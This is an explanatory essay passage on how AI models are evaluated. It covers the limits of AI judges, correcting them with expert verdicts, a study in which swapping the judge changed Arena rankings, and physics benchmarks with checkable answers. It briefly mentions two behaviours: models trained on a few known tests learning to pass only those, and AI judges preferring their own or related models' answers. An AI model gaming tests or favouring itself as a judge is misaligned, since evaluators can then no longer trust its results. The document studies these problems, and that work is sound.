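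Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions when the models are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the ranking can still be wrong. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a test of general knowledge, graded that test's ten leading models, their order changed substantially. If a judge's grades are correct in a share r of cases, a model's score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, the judge's ranking is guaranteed to be correct only for models more than 2(1 − r) apart. For a judge that is correct 85% of the time, that is 30 percentage points, while leading models often differ by one or two.

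A small set of expert verdicts can correct such a judge. The evaluator has the judge grade a very large number of answers and experts grade n of them, measures how far the judge is off on those n, and subtracts the error from the judge's overall average. This removes the bias. How many expert verdicts it saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the number of expert verdicts falls to:

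n × (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert verdicts without a judge therefore still needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many verdicts the judge supplies. In experiments, they saw larger savings only when the best models of the day judged much weaker ones.

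The same mathematics applies when the cheap judge is a person, and Dorner and colleagues mention crowd workers standing in for experts. Arena's voters could fill that role. If two models were 7 rating points apart, it would take about 26,000 expert verdicts to determine which one experts prefer. If voters agreed with the experts 80% of the time and erred equally in both directions, the correlation ρ would be 0.6, and the experts would still have to judge about 16,600 battles. At 60% agreement, they would have to judge about 25,000.

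A judge's usefulness also depends heavily on which model does the judging. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI models judge 4,000 Arena battles from 2025 among nine systems. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. Han and Kim had predicted in advance that the judges' rankings would closely match the voters' even if their individual verdicts didn't. The nine systems form 36 pairs, and the table shows how many of these each judge put in the opposite order from the voters:

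| Judge | Rank correlation with the voters | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

A random order would reverse 18 pairs on average, so Luna's ranking was barely better than chance. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may be the cause. The typical correlation was below the predicted threshold of 0.8 even when Luna was excluded.

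Opus and Sonnet, the two larger Claude models, agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. The larger models may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation, as the model judges in DSArena seemed to do, but Han and Kim didn't test this. They may instead have favored Claude models. Arena reports that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Opus and Sonnet placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while the voters placed it seventh. Only checking the answers could show whether the two judges were biased or had detected merits that voters missed.

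Asking a second judge is a limited safeguard. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, but both agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, and the exception was the same pair for both. In a separate Arena analysis that Han and Kim cite, when twelve AI judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. That figure doesn't show who was right, because each battle had only one vote and nobody had checked the answers.

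### Checks that need no competent voter

Some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's impression of them. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem they meant, but they don't have to follow the proof. AI agents have used proof checkers to settle problems that very few people could judge, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, for which OpenAI published a formal proof.

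Software tests are a less complete check, because they cover only the cases someone has written down. Wen and colleagues used programming problems that came with 34 tests on average, while their raters wrote two or three. A larger set catches more faults, but a model trained to pass a few known tests can learn to pass only those.

An AI agent can evaluate an app or a website by trying to use the finished product. In November 2026, Arena described agents that evaluate apps this way, and said that training a model only on their verdicts raised the model's rating by 50 points. The agent is still an AI judge and can be wrong.

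Physics calculations are harder to check, because no program can confirm every step, but they often end in a number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem asks for the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a four-dimensional setup. A physicist who had worked on the original five-dimensional version needed about a day to adapt the calculation, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

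The specialists' answers were often formulas, which people can write in many equivalent ways. The researchers therefore specified values for the quantities in each problem, so that the answer became a number or a list of numbers too unusual to guess. Asking an AI model to decide whether two formulas matched would have added another source of error.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working on its own with web access, got 49 of the 50 right for an average of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34. Each agent attempted the full set only once under these conditions, so small differences between them may be chance. No other model solved the one problem Astra missed, and its solution involves a play on the question's wording.

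The researchers initially gave Astra a lower score because several more of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected result in every case.

The check worked even though the solver was more accurate than the people who wrote the key. A mismatch between two definite numbers gave the experts a reason to look again, and finding a mistake in a calculation they knew well was easier than doing a new calculation. But if a model had made the same mistake as the expert, the numbers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look.

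### What a vote would have recorded

Imagine that Arena's visitors had put these 50 problems equally often to Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models solved 34 of them, only Astra solved another 15, and neither solved the last. If voters noticed every error and split evenly on the rest, Astra would have a large lead. If they noticed few or none, and style favored neither model, most of that lead would disappear:

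| How often voters notice that only Astra is right | Astra's share of decisive votes | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 65% | 108 points |
| One time in ten | 51.5% | 10 points |
| Never | 50% | 0 points |

The bottom rows are less surprising. On the Page time problem, Gemini used formulas for five dimensions when the question was about four. Chandra and colleagues say an expert might find this error obvious, but they don't believe any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Most visitors would see two technical answers with different numbers and have no way to choose between them.

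Expert voters would have done better on most of the problems, but not on the ones with faulty solutions. A physicist who had worked out such a problem beforehand would have seen that Astra's correct answer differed from their own and voted against it, or called both answers bad. The benchmark's organizers had a reason to go back and correct their marks, whereas Arena would have added the vote to Astra's record.

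### Tasks without a check

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a correct number doesn't show that the argument behind it is sound. A model could reach the right value through an invalid step, and a physicist who reused the method would repeat the error. Someone has to read the derivation, unless it is in a form that a proof checker can verify.

There is also no answer key for choosing a research problem. Chandra and colleagues observed that agents asked for new problems tended to dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They also found agents poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original one proved too hard. These are informal impressions that the researchers say they can't quantify, as is typical of judgments about research taste.

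Business decisions raise the same difficulty. *EuroExec* (2026) tests models on open-ended tasks for European executives and treats human evaluation as the best available method. It acknowledges that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. The results of a real decision could be a better guide, but they may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice.

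Poems and messages of sympathy have no answer key, but a vote directly measures the reader's response, which is a large part of what makes them good. Corporate strategy, medical advice for an unusual patient and plans for a research program are harder to judge, because an answer can be badly wrong and no one can tell by reading it. Judging these answers requires specialists with time to investigate, perhaps helped by debate. People can measure how often this method errs on questions with known answers, but they would have to assume that it errs about as often on questions without them.
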